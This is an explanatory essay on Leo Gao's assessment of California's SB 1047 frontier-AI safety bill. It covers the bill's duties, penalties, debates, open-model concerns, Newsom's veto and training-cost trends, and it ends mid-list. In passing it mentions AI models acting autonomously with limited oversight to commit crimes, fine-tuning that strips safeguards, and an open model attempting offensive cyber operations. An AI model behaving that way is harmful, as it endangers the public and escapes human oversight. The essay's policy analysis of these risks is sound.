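# Leo Gao's assessment of California's AI safety bill SB 1047

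## What SB 1047 required and who supported it

Leo Gao is a safety researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His post *My takes on SB-1047*, published on the online forum LessWrong on 9 September 2024, assesses a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He had decided to sign a letter supporting the bill after reading its full text.

SB 1047 was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. California's legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so none of the duties described below took effect. The bill was meant to make companies that build "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, plan for catastrophes, test for them and take reasonable precautions against them.

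### Which models, and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, applied only to "covered models". These were models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The two thresholds coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. At half that price, a developer could use up to 2×10^26 operations before the bill applied, because training would not cost more than $100 million until then.

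A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. A startup that fine-tuned another company's model for less than that had no duties as a developer. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to revise the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. Wiener's office said that a covered model would be substantially more powerful than any AI existing at the time, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

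Many of the duties extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, such as plain copies and copies combined with other software. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives is oddly drafted. It covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost *above* $10 million, so read literally, it excludes the cheap fine-tunes that a malicious user would be most likely to make. This was almost certainly unintended, since the same text required developers to test for the effects of later modifications, including fine-tuning.

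The harms in view were very large ones. The bill listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
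- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A model also had to have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it, a phrase the bill does not define. The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have got elsewhere. The second was harm caused by a larger software system that included the model, if the model did not materially contribute to the system's ability to cause it. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

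### What a developer had to do

The bill required developers to do most of the work before they started training a model. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded, expert adversaries, often states. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative under its own control. The press called this a kill switch, though it would not have affected copies that other people had already downloaded. Before carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

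The centre of the bill was a written plan, the safety and security protocol or SSP. In it the developer had to set out:

- protections that, if carried out, would meet its duty of reasonable care, the standard in negligence law that asks what precautions a reasonable person would take given the risks and the costs;
- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including after somebody modified them;
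- the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown.

The plan had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The company had to make a senior employee responsible for compliance and review the plan every year. It had to publish a copy, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety or trade secrets or to comply with confidentiality laws, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The bill let the company decide which tests to run and what results should stop a release.

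Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The same rules applied to using the model inside the company for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

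The bill set yearly requirements for developers once a model was in use. From 1 January 2026, each developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. An officer at least as senior as the chief technology officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, including an estimate of the risk that the company's own protocol would be insufficient. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

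SB 1047 also set rules for operators of large computing clusters and protected whistleblowers. Operators had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, ask what it was for, and be able to shut those resources down. These rules applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, at which 10^26 operations would take a little under twelve days. The bill also protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that their company was breaking the rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Warnings about such a risk were protected even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. The protections extended to contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and developers had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

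### Penalties

The Attorney General could sue to enforce the bill. For a violation on or after 1 January 2026, the court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the bottom of the covered range, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

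These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though the harm did not need to reach $500 million. A company that failed to publish its protocol without causing such harm or danger faced no percentage penalty. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction ordering it to comply, and could seek damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. In a disaster large enough to count as critical harm, damages would probably have been the larger threat to a company, since $10 million is a fiftieth of the $500 million threshold.

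In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these would be conclusive. This would give companies a reason to write good protocols without the state dictating their contents.

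### How the bill became milder

The Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, and two Assembly committees then passed it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. Opposition from the technology industry grew as the bill advanced, and on 15 August Wiener accepted a long list of amendments in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring advocacy groups, explained the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Civil penalties against developers would now require actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas an earlier draft had allowed them for violations that hurt nobody. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.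 Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, a provision critics had cited to say the bill could send programmers to prison. Developers also now owed "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. This last change is important because the new standard concerns a developer's conduct rather than the outcome, so a careful company could be wrong about a model's safety without having broken the law.

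Some amendments strengthened the bill. They added binding rules for auditors and a duty to publish protocols and audit reports. They also narrowed the exclusion for public information to what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so the exclusion would not cover a model that pieced together a weapon from obscure virology papers. Overall, though, the amendments left the state with much less power to act before anything had gone wrong. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, and the Senate passed it the next day.

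### Supporters and opponents

Several of the changes came from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* recorded that Anthropic had also asked for other changes, including the removal of customer checks by computing clusters, but those checks stayed in. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Newsom a favourable assessment of the amended bill. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing it the same day.

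Amodei gave the bill guarded support. In the letter from Anthropic (2024), he wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company was not certain of this. The first benefit he gave was that the bill would make developers more honest about safety. Several already had safety protocols, but some had none, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. He also expected that tying liability to the quality of the protocol would push companies towards plans that worked. He worried about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, the ambiguous role of the auditors, and whistleblower protections that he thought were open to abuse. He considered the burden manageable for a company like his.

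Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, objected to a state imposing the duties but hardly to the duties themselves. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and belonged with federal agencies that had the expertise. He said that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute that expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Amodei granted that federal action might be best in theory, but he feared that Congress would not act in time, with serious misuse possible in as little as one to three years. Much of the disagreement between the two companies was about how soon Congress would act.

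The warning about an exodus was weaker than it sounded, because the bill defined developers by what they trained, regardless of where they had their offices. The bill's academic supporters pointed out that it would apply to anyone doing business in the state. A company could perhaps have avoided the bill's requirements by withholding its models from Californians, a possibility Kwon also raised, but it would have given up a very large market.

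Opposition from Democrats in Congress was more awkward for Wiener, since they were his own party. On 15 August, eight California members of the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They wrote that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (quoted in Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, reviewed the amended bill and still opposed it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting, but thought the bill focused on speculative dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as scams and non-consensual pornography. They also thought that controlling the physical materials for weapons would do more good than controlling models.

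Critics also feared that the bill would harm open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and alter. This concern was valid, and the amendments did not fully address it. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, but the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards also covered derivatives controlled by others. A company would therefore have had a reason to keep a dangerous model closed if its safeguards were easy to remove. Whether that counts against the bill depends on how dangerous one expects such models to become.

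Other opponents included Google, Mozilla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. An industry coalition made a more basic objection in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), arguing that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models instead of their development and that no amendment could fix this.

Some of the field's best-known scientists supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They noted that it created no licences, required no official permission to train or release a model, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable (liable regardless of fault) for a catastrophe. They wrote this on 7 August, before the amendments made the bill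 milder still. But Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, opposed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, supported it (Fortune, 2024), as did Hollywood actors and several large trade unions.

In September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and guard against them. The signers included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety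 Bill* counted 113 names, including 37 people then working for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those 37 were a small share of their companies' staff, but they were publicly contradicting their employers about their own work. Some of the signers chose to remain anonymous.

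## Gao's case for a bill he thought too weak

Gao read the whole bill to form his own opinion instead of deferring to the people around him. He checked his understanding of two legal terms, "reasonable care" and "materially contribute", with a law professor. One of the bill's sponsors had recommended the professor, who had taken no part in drafting the bill or lobbying for it. Gao wrote that he would have preferred a completely independent lawyer, but that this would have cost too much and taken too long. The professor's connection to the sponsor matters a little because much of Gao's case depends on how courts would interpret those terms.

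### Turning voluntary practice into law

Gao thought the final bill was "quite mild". A company training a very expensive model would have to write a safety plan, test the model and say when it would shut the model down. He thought this was very similar to what the leading companies were already doing, but he still wanted the law to require it, because otherwise the companies could stop. He also noted that existing plans made no hard commitments about when to halt training, and he hoped the bill would change that. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI, similarly wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill did remarkably little, given how fiercely people were fighting over it.

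Gao's summary differs from the final text in several places. He wrote that the safety and security protocol had to explain why it was "not possible" to cause critical harm with the model. The final text required only protections that would satisfy the company's duty to take reasonable care against *unreasonable* risks. He also thought companies would file the full protocol with the Attorney General, but the Attorney General would have received the redacted copy and could have requested the rest. Both mistakes make the bill look stricter than it was, so correcting them helps his argument.

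The bill was also stricter than Gao described in other ways. He discussed penalties only for cases where a critical harm had happened, but the Attorney General could have gone to court over much smaller harms, or before any harm occurred. He also left out the yearly outside audits and the 72-hour incident reports. "Mild" is still a fair description, because the bill had no licences or approval process, but it required more than companies' existing safety plans.

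In a footnote, Gao raised the opposite worry, that the state's new board could raise the computing thresholds until the bill covered nothing. The board could have approved higher thresholds, but the bill also required the state to keep the definition covering models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. An attempt to exempt every model would therefore probably have been challenged in court.

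Gao's fear that companies might abandon voluntary commitments came partly true in February 2026. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and stated that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

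Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

The old promise had been weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund pointed to a footnote in the policy's second version, from October 2024. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. They also noted that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added public risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise to pause, the kind of commitment Gao had already found missing in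 2024, but continued to write plans and run tests, which were the practices he mainly had in mind.

SB 1047 would still have allowed changes to the old policy, because a company could have rewritten its protocol as long as it published the new version within 30 days. But neither that company nor its competitors could have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have partly answered Anthropic's complaint about acting alone. How much this helped would have depended on what courts considered reasonable. A commenter on Aaronson's post predicted that companies would all file the same plan, since the best defence in court is to have done what everyone else did. Every company would then have shared any flaw in that plan.

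### Reasonable care

Gao explained reasonable care as doing the cost-benefit analysis a reasonable person would have done. Driving at 2 mph would prevent nearly all road deaths, but the law does not require it, because the benefits of driving at a normal speed far outweigh the harm from accidents. Similarly, a company could release a model with some remaining risk if removing the risk would cost too much and the benefits of release were far greater.

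The American judge Learned Hand put this idea as a formula in 1947. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would remove. Courts rarely calculate it in numbers, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, and that an extra safeguard would halve this chance. The safeguard is then worth $5 million. A careful company must adopt it if it costs $2 million, but not if it costs $50 million. Now suppose the company had good grounds to put the chance of disaster at one in a million. The same safeguard would be worth only $5,000, and the company could skip it.

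Gao gave an example of a harm that a company could not foresee. The company tests an open model thoroughly, finds that it cannot help make a biological weapon, and releases it. A few years later, a breakthrough in scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) enables somebody to make a weapon with the old model. Gao thought the company would not be liable, since it could not reasonably have anticipated the breakthrough. This is probably right if the breakthrough is a real surprise. But the bill required companies to test for the effects of later modifications, including combining the model with other software, so a company that ignored the ordinary, steady improvement of scaffolding would have been in a much weaker position.

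He concluded that the standard was "too weak to prevent AI from killing everyone". He did not explain why, but the numerical example suggests a reason. The answer depends heavily on the estimated probability of disaster, and nobody has good data on how likely an unprecedented disaster is. The company makes the estimate first, and a court may examine it only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late for the very worst outcomes. Another commenter on Gao's post had a similar doubt and wondered whether stricter liability would be wiser until people had more experience with very capable systems.

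Gao also thought the standard was so weak that people who opposed the bill because of it were overreacting. This view has good support. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that ordinary negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributed some of the disagreement to possible misreadings of the text. But a law can be too weak to prevent a catastrophe and still be costly to follow, so Gao's view of the danger does not by itself show that the critics were overreacting.

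Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the start, argued the critics' case in *SB 1047 is Amended*. He feared that the bill would in practice impose strict liability, especially on developers of open models, because a court would treat a good safety plan as only one of many factors and a jury might find fault with any plan after a disaster. He also argued that the bill required compliance with safety standards that did not yet exist. Gao's account fits the text of the bill better, since a company that took reasonable care would have had a defence. But the text cannot settle Ball's concern about how judges and juries would apply the law after mass casualties.

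Some of Ball's other objections were weaker. He warned that almost any model could be tricked into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, but the bill counted a cyberattack as a critical harm only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. He also complained that the bill ignored trade-offs between safety and performance, but weighing such trade-offs is a large part of taking reasonable care.

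Ball and Gao agreed more than their conclusions suggest. Ball granted that if AI were about to become dangerous enough to warrant a response, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest options. He did not think anyone had shown that such danger was near, and he wanted policy to respond to known facts rather than predictions. Gao expected catastrophic risks to arrive and wanted rules in place beforehand. Ball also objected that the bill created the conditions for further regulation, which was a large part of its appeal to Gao.

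### When a model has contributed to a harm

The bill's other test for liability was whether a model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Gao called this "materially contributing", a phrase the bill used only in its exclusion for models combined with other software. He warned that the concept was less well established than reasonable care. He understood it to require that the model be "strongly counterfactual", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it.

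He applied this to a terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon:

| What the model did | Would it count, in Gao's view? |
|---|---|
| Gave the same advice as Google | No |
| Halved the cost of the weapon | Probably not |
| Cut the cost a hundredfold | Probably |
| Gave advice that no human expert would give, for moral reasons | Probably |

Gao argued that halving the cost of an attack probably would not count as materially enabling it, because a determined terrorist would have paid double. Under a similar test in the section-by-section summary, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. But the answer then depends on the attacker. If a weapon costs $2 million without the model and $1 million with it, a group with only $1.5 million needs the model to succeed. A court could find that the model materially enabled that group's attack, even though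 it only halved the cost.

Gao added that information already available to the public did not count. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the exclusion covered only information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", and that the law expects very little of an ordinary person. A company might therefore be liable for explaining a published paper that few people could understand. According to the reply, this was possible and justified. If a model translates the jargon for someone who could not have followed it, a court should ask whether the harm would have happened without the model. If the attacker could easily have hired an unscrupulous expert, the translation probably made no material difference.

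The commenter then compared the model to a brilliant bioengineering teacher whose online videos reach thousands of students, one of whom builds a weapon. The commenter asked why the maker of an equally good chatbot should be liable when the teacher is not. Another participant replied that the bill's test was what people could get access to, which is broader than what they already knew, and that smaller models outside the bill already made most existing knowledge accessible. The participant also argued that a chatbot is closer to a private tutor than to a broadcaster, and that the police would certainly investigate a tutor who helped a student design a weapon and plan its release. The participant added that amateurs do not currently carry out such attacks without expert help, so it would be an important change if they began to.

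The replies were right about the bill's text. The exclusion counted any source other than a covered model or its derivatives, so it would have covered more information as smaller models improved. The comparison also leaves out the reasonable care standard, under which a company would not have been liable merely because its model explained things well. The commenter still had a point that the bill would have treated the same explanation differently depending on whether it came from a person or a large model.

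Another commenter asked whether large-scale fraud with cloned voices, or sexual deepfakes of thousands of children, might cause $500 million in damages and so trigger the bill. After getting no explanation, the commenter asked again in a separate post, *What prevents SB 1047 from triggering on deep fake porn*. One person answered that current models could already do these things. The commenter replied that existing models could not yet make such videos, and that better models might clone a voice from less audio.

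Under the bill's definitions, a criminal who used a model as a tool for fraud would not have fit the categories for weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The category for autonomous crime required the model to act with little human oversight, so it could have covered an AI agent that ran a huge phone scam largely on its own, but not a human fraudster with a voice-cloning program. A prosecutor could have tried to fit mass fraud or abuse into the category for other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. The bill did not rule this out, but it would have been a stretch.

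### Open models

Gao expected the bill to have no effect on open models in the near term, because they would not be powerful enough to contribute materially to critical harm. Later ones might be, and he doubted that anyone could then build safeguards into an open model that would survive $10 million of further training. He thought it reasonable to withhold a model if all of the following were true:

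- without its safeguards, it could cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage;
- somebody could remove the safeguards for less than $10 million using attacks that were already known;
- the benefits of releasing it without safeguards did not outweigh the costs of the harm.

Since Gao thought the safeguards would be so hard to protect, a dangerous open model would nearly always meet the second condition. The decision would then depend on how dangerous the model was and how much good it would do.

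The $10 million figure came from Gao's understanding that the original developer was responsible for cheap fine-tunes by other people. Read literally, however, the bill's oddly drafted definition of a derivative excluded cheap fine-tunes. At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, it covered only fine-tunes using between 10^25 and 3×10^25 operations. If the price fell to a third of that, even the largest of these would cost no more than $10 million, and the definition would cover no fine-tunes at all. Gao's conclusion could still be right despite this error, because the developer also had to avoid producing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of *enabling* critical harm, and a model whose safeguards can be removed cheaply may pose such a risk. But the definition would have helped a defendant's lawyers argue that the developer was not responsible for cheap fine-tunes.

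Even as intended, the rule was demanding. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Aaron Roth doubted that a developer could evaluate every model that somebody might make with $9.9 million of fine-tuning. Nick Moran pointed out that other kinds of modification had no spending limit. For example, somebody could spend any amount on software that used a harmless coding model to search for cyberweapons, and the original developer might still be responsible. Moran thought this effectively outlawed releasing the weights of any covered model.

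Aaronson replied that removing the rule on derivatives would gut the bill, because people had already shown that fine-tuning could easily strip out a model's safeguards. He argued that a company should not publish a model's weights if it knew the model could help anyone start a pandemic once its safeguards were removed. This is persuasive for a model with a known danger, but it does not answer Moran's point about dangers that depend on software nobody has written yet. For those, the developer's protection would have been the limit on what reasonable care can require, and Gao relied on that limit too.

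Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought the bill set its threshold for harm too low. His *Thoughts on SB-1047* (Greenblatt, 2024), written on 30 May, discussed an earlier version that exempted developers who could show that their models lacked hazardous capabilities. He supported the bill overall and accepted that it would in effect stop companies from opening up hazardous models, but he was unsure that this was worthwhile for models that could do only $500 million of damage. One alternative he suggested was to cover models that could enable a small team of moderately competent people to kill more than a million people. When the exemption was later removed, he thought the change would raise costs without improving safety.

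Like Gao, Greenblatt did not think the bill would be enough to make AI safe, and neither saw terrorists using chatbots as the main danger. Greenblatt also worried that officials might apply the law far more strictly than its drafters intended, or that companies might get away with poor tests. Gao wrote little about enforcement in his post, although a law based on reasonableness depends heavily on who enforces it.

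The best direct evidence on Gao's near-term prediction is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

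People who had the AI were more likely to grow cells successfully (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. If an attacker could keep trying, a 1.4-fold improvement would cut the cost of each success by about 30%, and a 2.6-fold improvement by about 62%. By Gao's test, the first would probably not count as a material contribution, and the second would be borderline at most. The models tested were closed and led the field in mid-2025, so the open models of the time were unlikely to have done better.

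But so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The participants were beginners, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could no longer make a strong argument that a given model's biological risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It also complained that laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

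Open models had clearly advanced in cybersecurity by the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a computer network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A simulated attack falls far short of $500 million of real damage, and a skilled attacker might not need the model. Gao's prediction therefore looks right for at least the first year after he made it, but by July 2026 a developer could no longer assume it was true without testing.

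## Newsom's veto compared with Gao's view

Gao and Governor Newsom both thought SB 1047 would leave serious dangers unaddressed, but Gao supported the bill and Newsom vetoed it. Newsom (2024) raised four main objections in his veto message. Gao had already written about most of the same points in his post, published 20 days earlier.

| Newsom's objection | Gao's position |
|---|---|
| Cost and computing power decide which models the bill covers | He accepted these thresholds, but noted that computing gets cheaper |
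| The bill could create a "false sense of security", since smaller models may be as dangerous | The bill is far from sufficient, but a step in the right direction |
| "Stringent standards" apply to basic functions, whatever the system is used for | The bill is "quite mild" and close to what leading companies already do |
| No empirical analysis of where AI is heading supports the bill | He offered no such analysis, but wanted rules in force early |

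### Where they agreed

Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, as SB 1047 would have required, and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences.

Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that risks to national security were a matter for the federal government. A "California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. Gao would have preferred federal regulation, but he had little sympathy for rejecting a state bill on those grounds. Both men accepted that California could act first, but they disagreed about whether this bill was good enough.

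### Whether the standards were stringent

The bill's text supports Gao's view of how demanding it was over Newsom's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the requirements as "not onerous" even before the August amendments softened them. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied to Newsom that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. This leaves out the yearly audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was the bill's strictest rule, but it covered only catastrophic risks. A company whose model only summarised emails would have had to test it and write reports, but could have released it.

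Newsom wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Those criteria make sense for a model that screens job applicants or helps diagnose patients, because the harm depends on the setting. They work much less well for the harms SB 1047 covers. A terrorist who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using it in a high-risk environment, and answering questions is about the most basic function a chatbot has. The developer of an open model may never learn where people use it. For these harms, it is reasonable to put duties on whoever trains the model.

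### False comfort or first step

Newsom and Gao drew opposite conclusions from the bill's weakness. Newsom feared that people would think the state had AI under control when it had regulated only the largest models. Gao thought much of the bill's effect would come through later laws, and guessed that passing it would create momentum for them.

Newsom gave no evidence that the public would relax, and it is hard to see why he chose a veto as the remedy. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious response is to extend the bill to them, but the veto left both large and small models without these rules. Extending the bill would also have covered startups and universities, and Newsom was already worried about curtailing innovation. He was in effect objecting that the bill covered too few models and also demanded too much. A law can have both problems, but fixing the first would have made the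 second worse.

Newsom made a better point about specialised models. A model trained only on biological data could be dangerous even if it took far less computing power to train than a general chatbot, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. Gao did not discuss such models.

### How soon a $100 million capability gets cheaper

In the footnote on how the board could leave the bill covering no models, Gao also noted that regulators could not lower the $100 million cost threshold because only the legislature could change it. A newly trained model had to exceed both the cost and the operations thresholds to be covered, so falling costs would have taken models out of the bill's scope without any decision by the board.

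Two trends make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put the first improvement at about threefold a year and the second at about 1.3-fold. Multiplied together, they cut the cost by a factor of about 3.9 a year. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, a capability that costs C today reaches the bill's floor after

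t = ln(C ÷ $100 million) ÷ ln(r) years.

A capability that costs exactly $100 million has t = 0, so it drops below the floor as soon as costs start to fall. A capability that costs $1 billion takes longer to drop below it.

Estimates of the fall in operations vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the AI research group Epoch AI, gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and 50. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, compared successive models that had reached the same score with less and less training. The table combines four of these figures with the 1.3-fold improvement in hardware.

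| Yearly fall in operations needed | Yearly fall in cost | Cost of a $100 million capability after one year | Time for a $1 billion capability to reach $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end) | 2.6-fold | $38 million | 2 years 5 months |
| 3-fold (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | 3.9-fold | $26 million | 1 year 8 months |
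| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 13-fold | $8 million | 11 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 78-fold | $1.3 million | 6 months |

At the 3.9-fold rate, a capability that cost $100 million on the day of the veto would have cost under $7 million two years later. At the 13-fold rate, it would have cost about $600,000. Adjusting the floor for inflation would have made capabilities fall below it slightly sooner.

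These figures are rough. The Epoch AI article called the evidence "pretty shoddy" because researchers often have only a handful of models to compare and companies rarely disclose how much computing they used. Some of the savings also require a stronger model to exist already, as in distillation, where developers train a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computing. A distilled model is a new model rather than a copy, so SB 1047's rules on derivatives probably would not have covered it.

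The bill would have continued to cover the newest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the computing used to train the most intensively trained models had grown about fivefold a year. With hardware improving 1.3-fold a year, spending on those models would rise nearly fourfold a year, much faster than the bill's cost floor. The first company to reach a dangerous capability would therefore probably have had to test for it and publish a protocol, but companies that matched it later and more cheaply would have had no such duties. For a capability that first cost $1 billion, the law would have given the public between six months and two and a half years of warning.

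Newsom was therefore right that cost is a poor guide to danger, and the problem would have grown quickly. But the legislature could have fixed it by letting the state lower the cost threshold, and the bill was still useful for the models most likely to reach new capabilities first. A lower threshold would eventually have failed too. *The Closing Window* (2026) pointed out that regulating AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

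### State law and federal law

Gao expected that if SB 1047 failed, a similar federal bill would become harder to pass. He thought the prospects for federal regulation were uncertain, especially if Donald Trump became president again. He also disagreed with OpenAI's claim that a state law would spread scarce experts too thinly. He wrote that the final bill created no substantial new regulator apart from a board that would mostly set thresholds.

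Gao thought that if strong federal rules arrived, SB 1047 could "degrade gracefully" into mostly deferring to federal regulators. Section 22609 of the bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), withdrew the state's rules "to the extent that it is preempted", or displaced, "by federal law". The clause added little, since the US Constitution already gives valid federal law priority, but it confirmed that the bill could be displaced one part at a time. Other provisions required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and required the state's auditing rules to be consistent with that guidance.

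Gao was assuming that the federal rules would be strong. The same clause would have given way to a federal law that banned state rules and put nothing in their place, and most federal activity after the veto was aimed at limiting state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration then tried without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounted:

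- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
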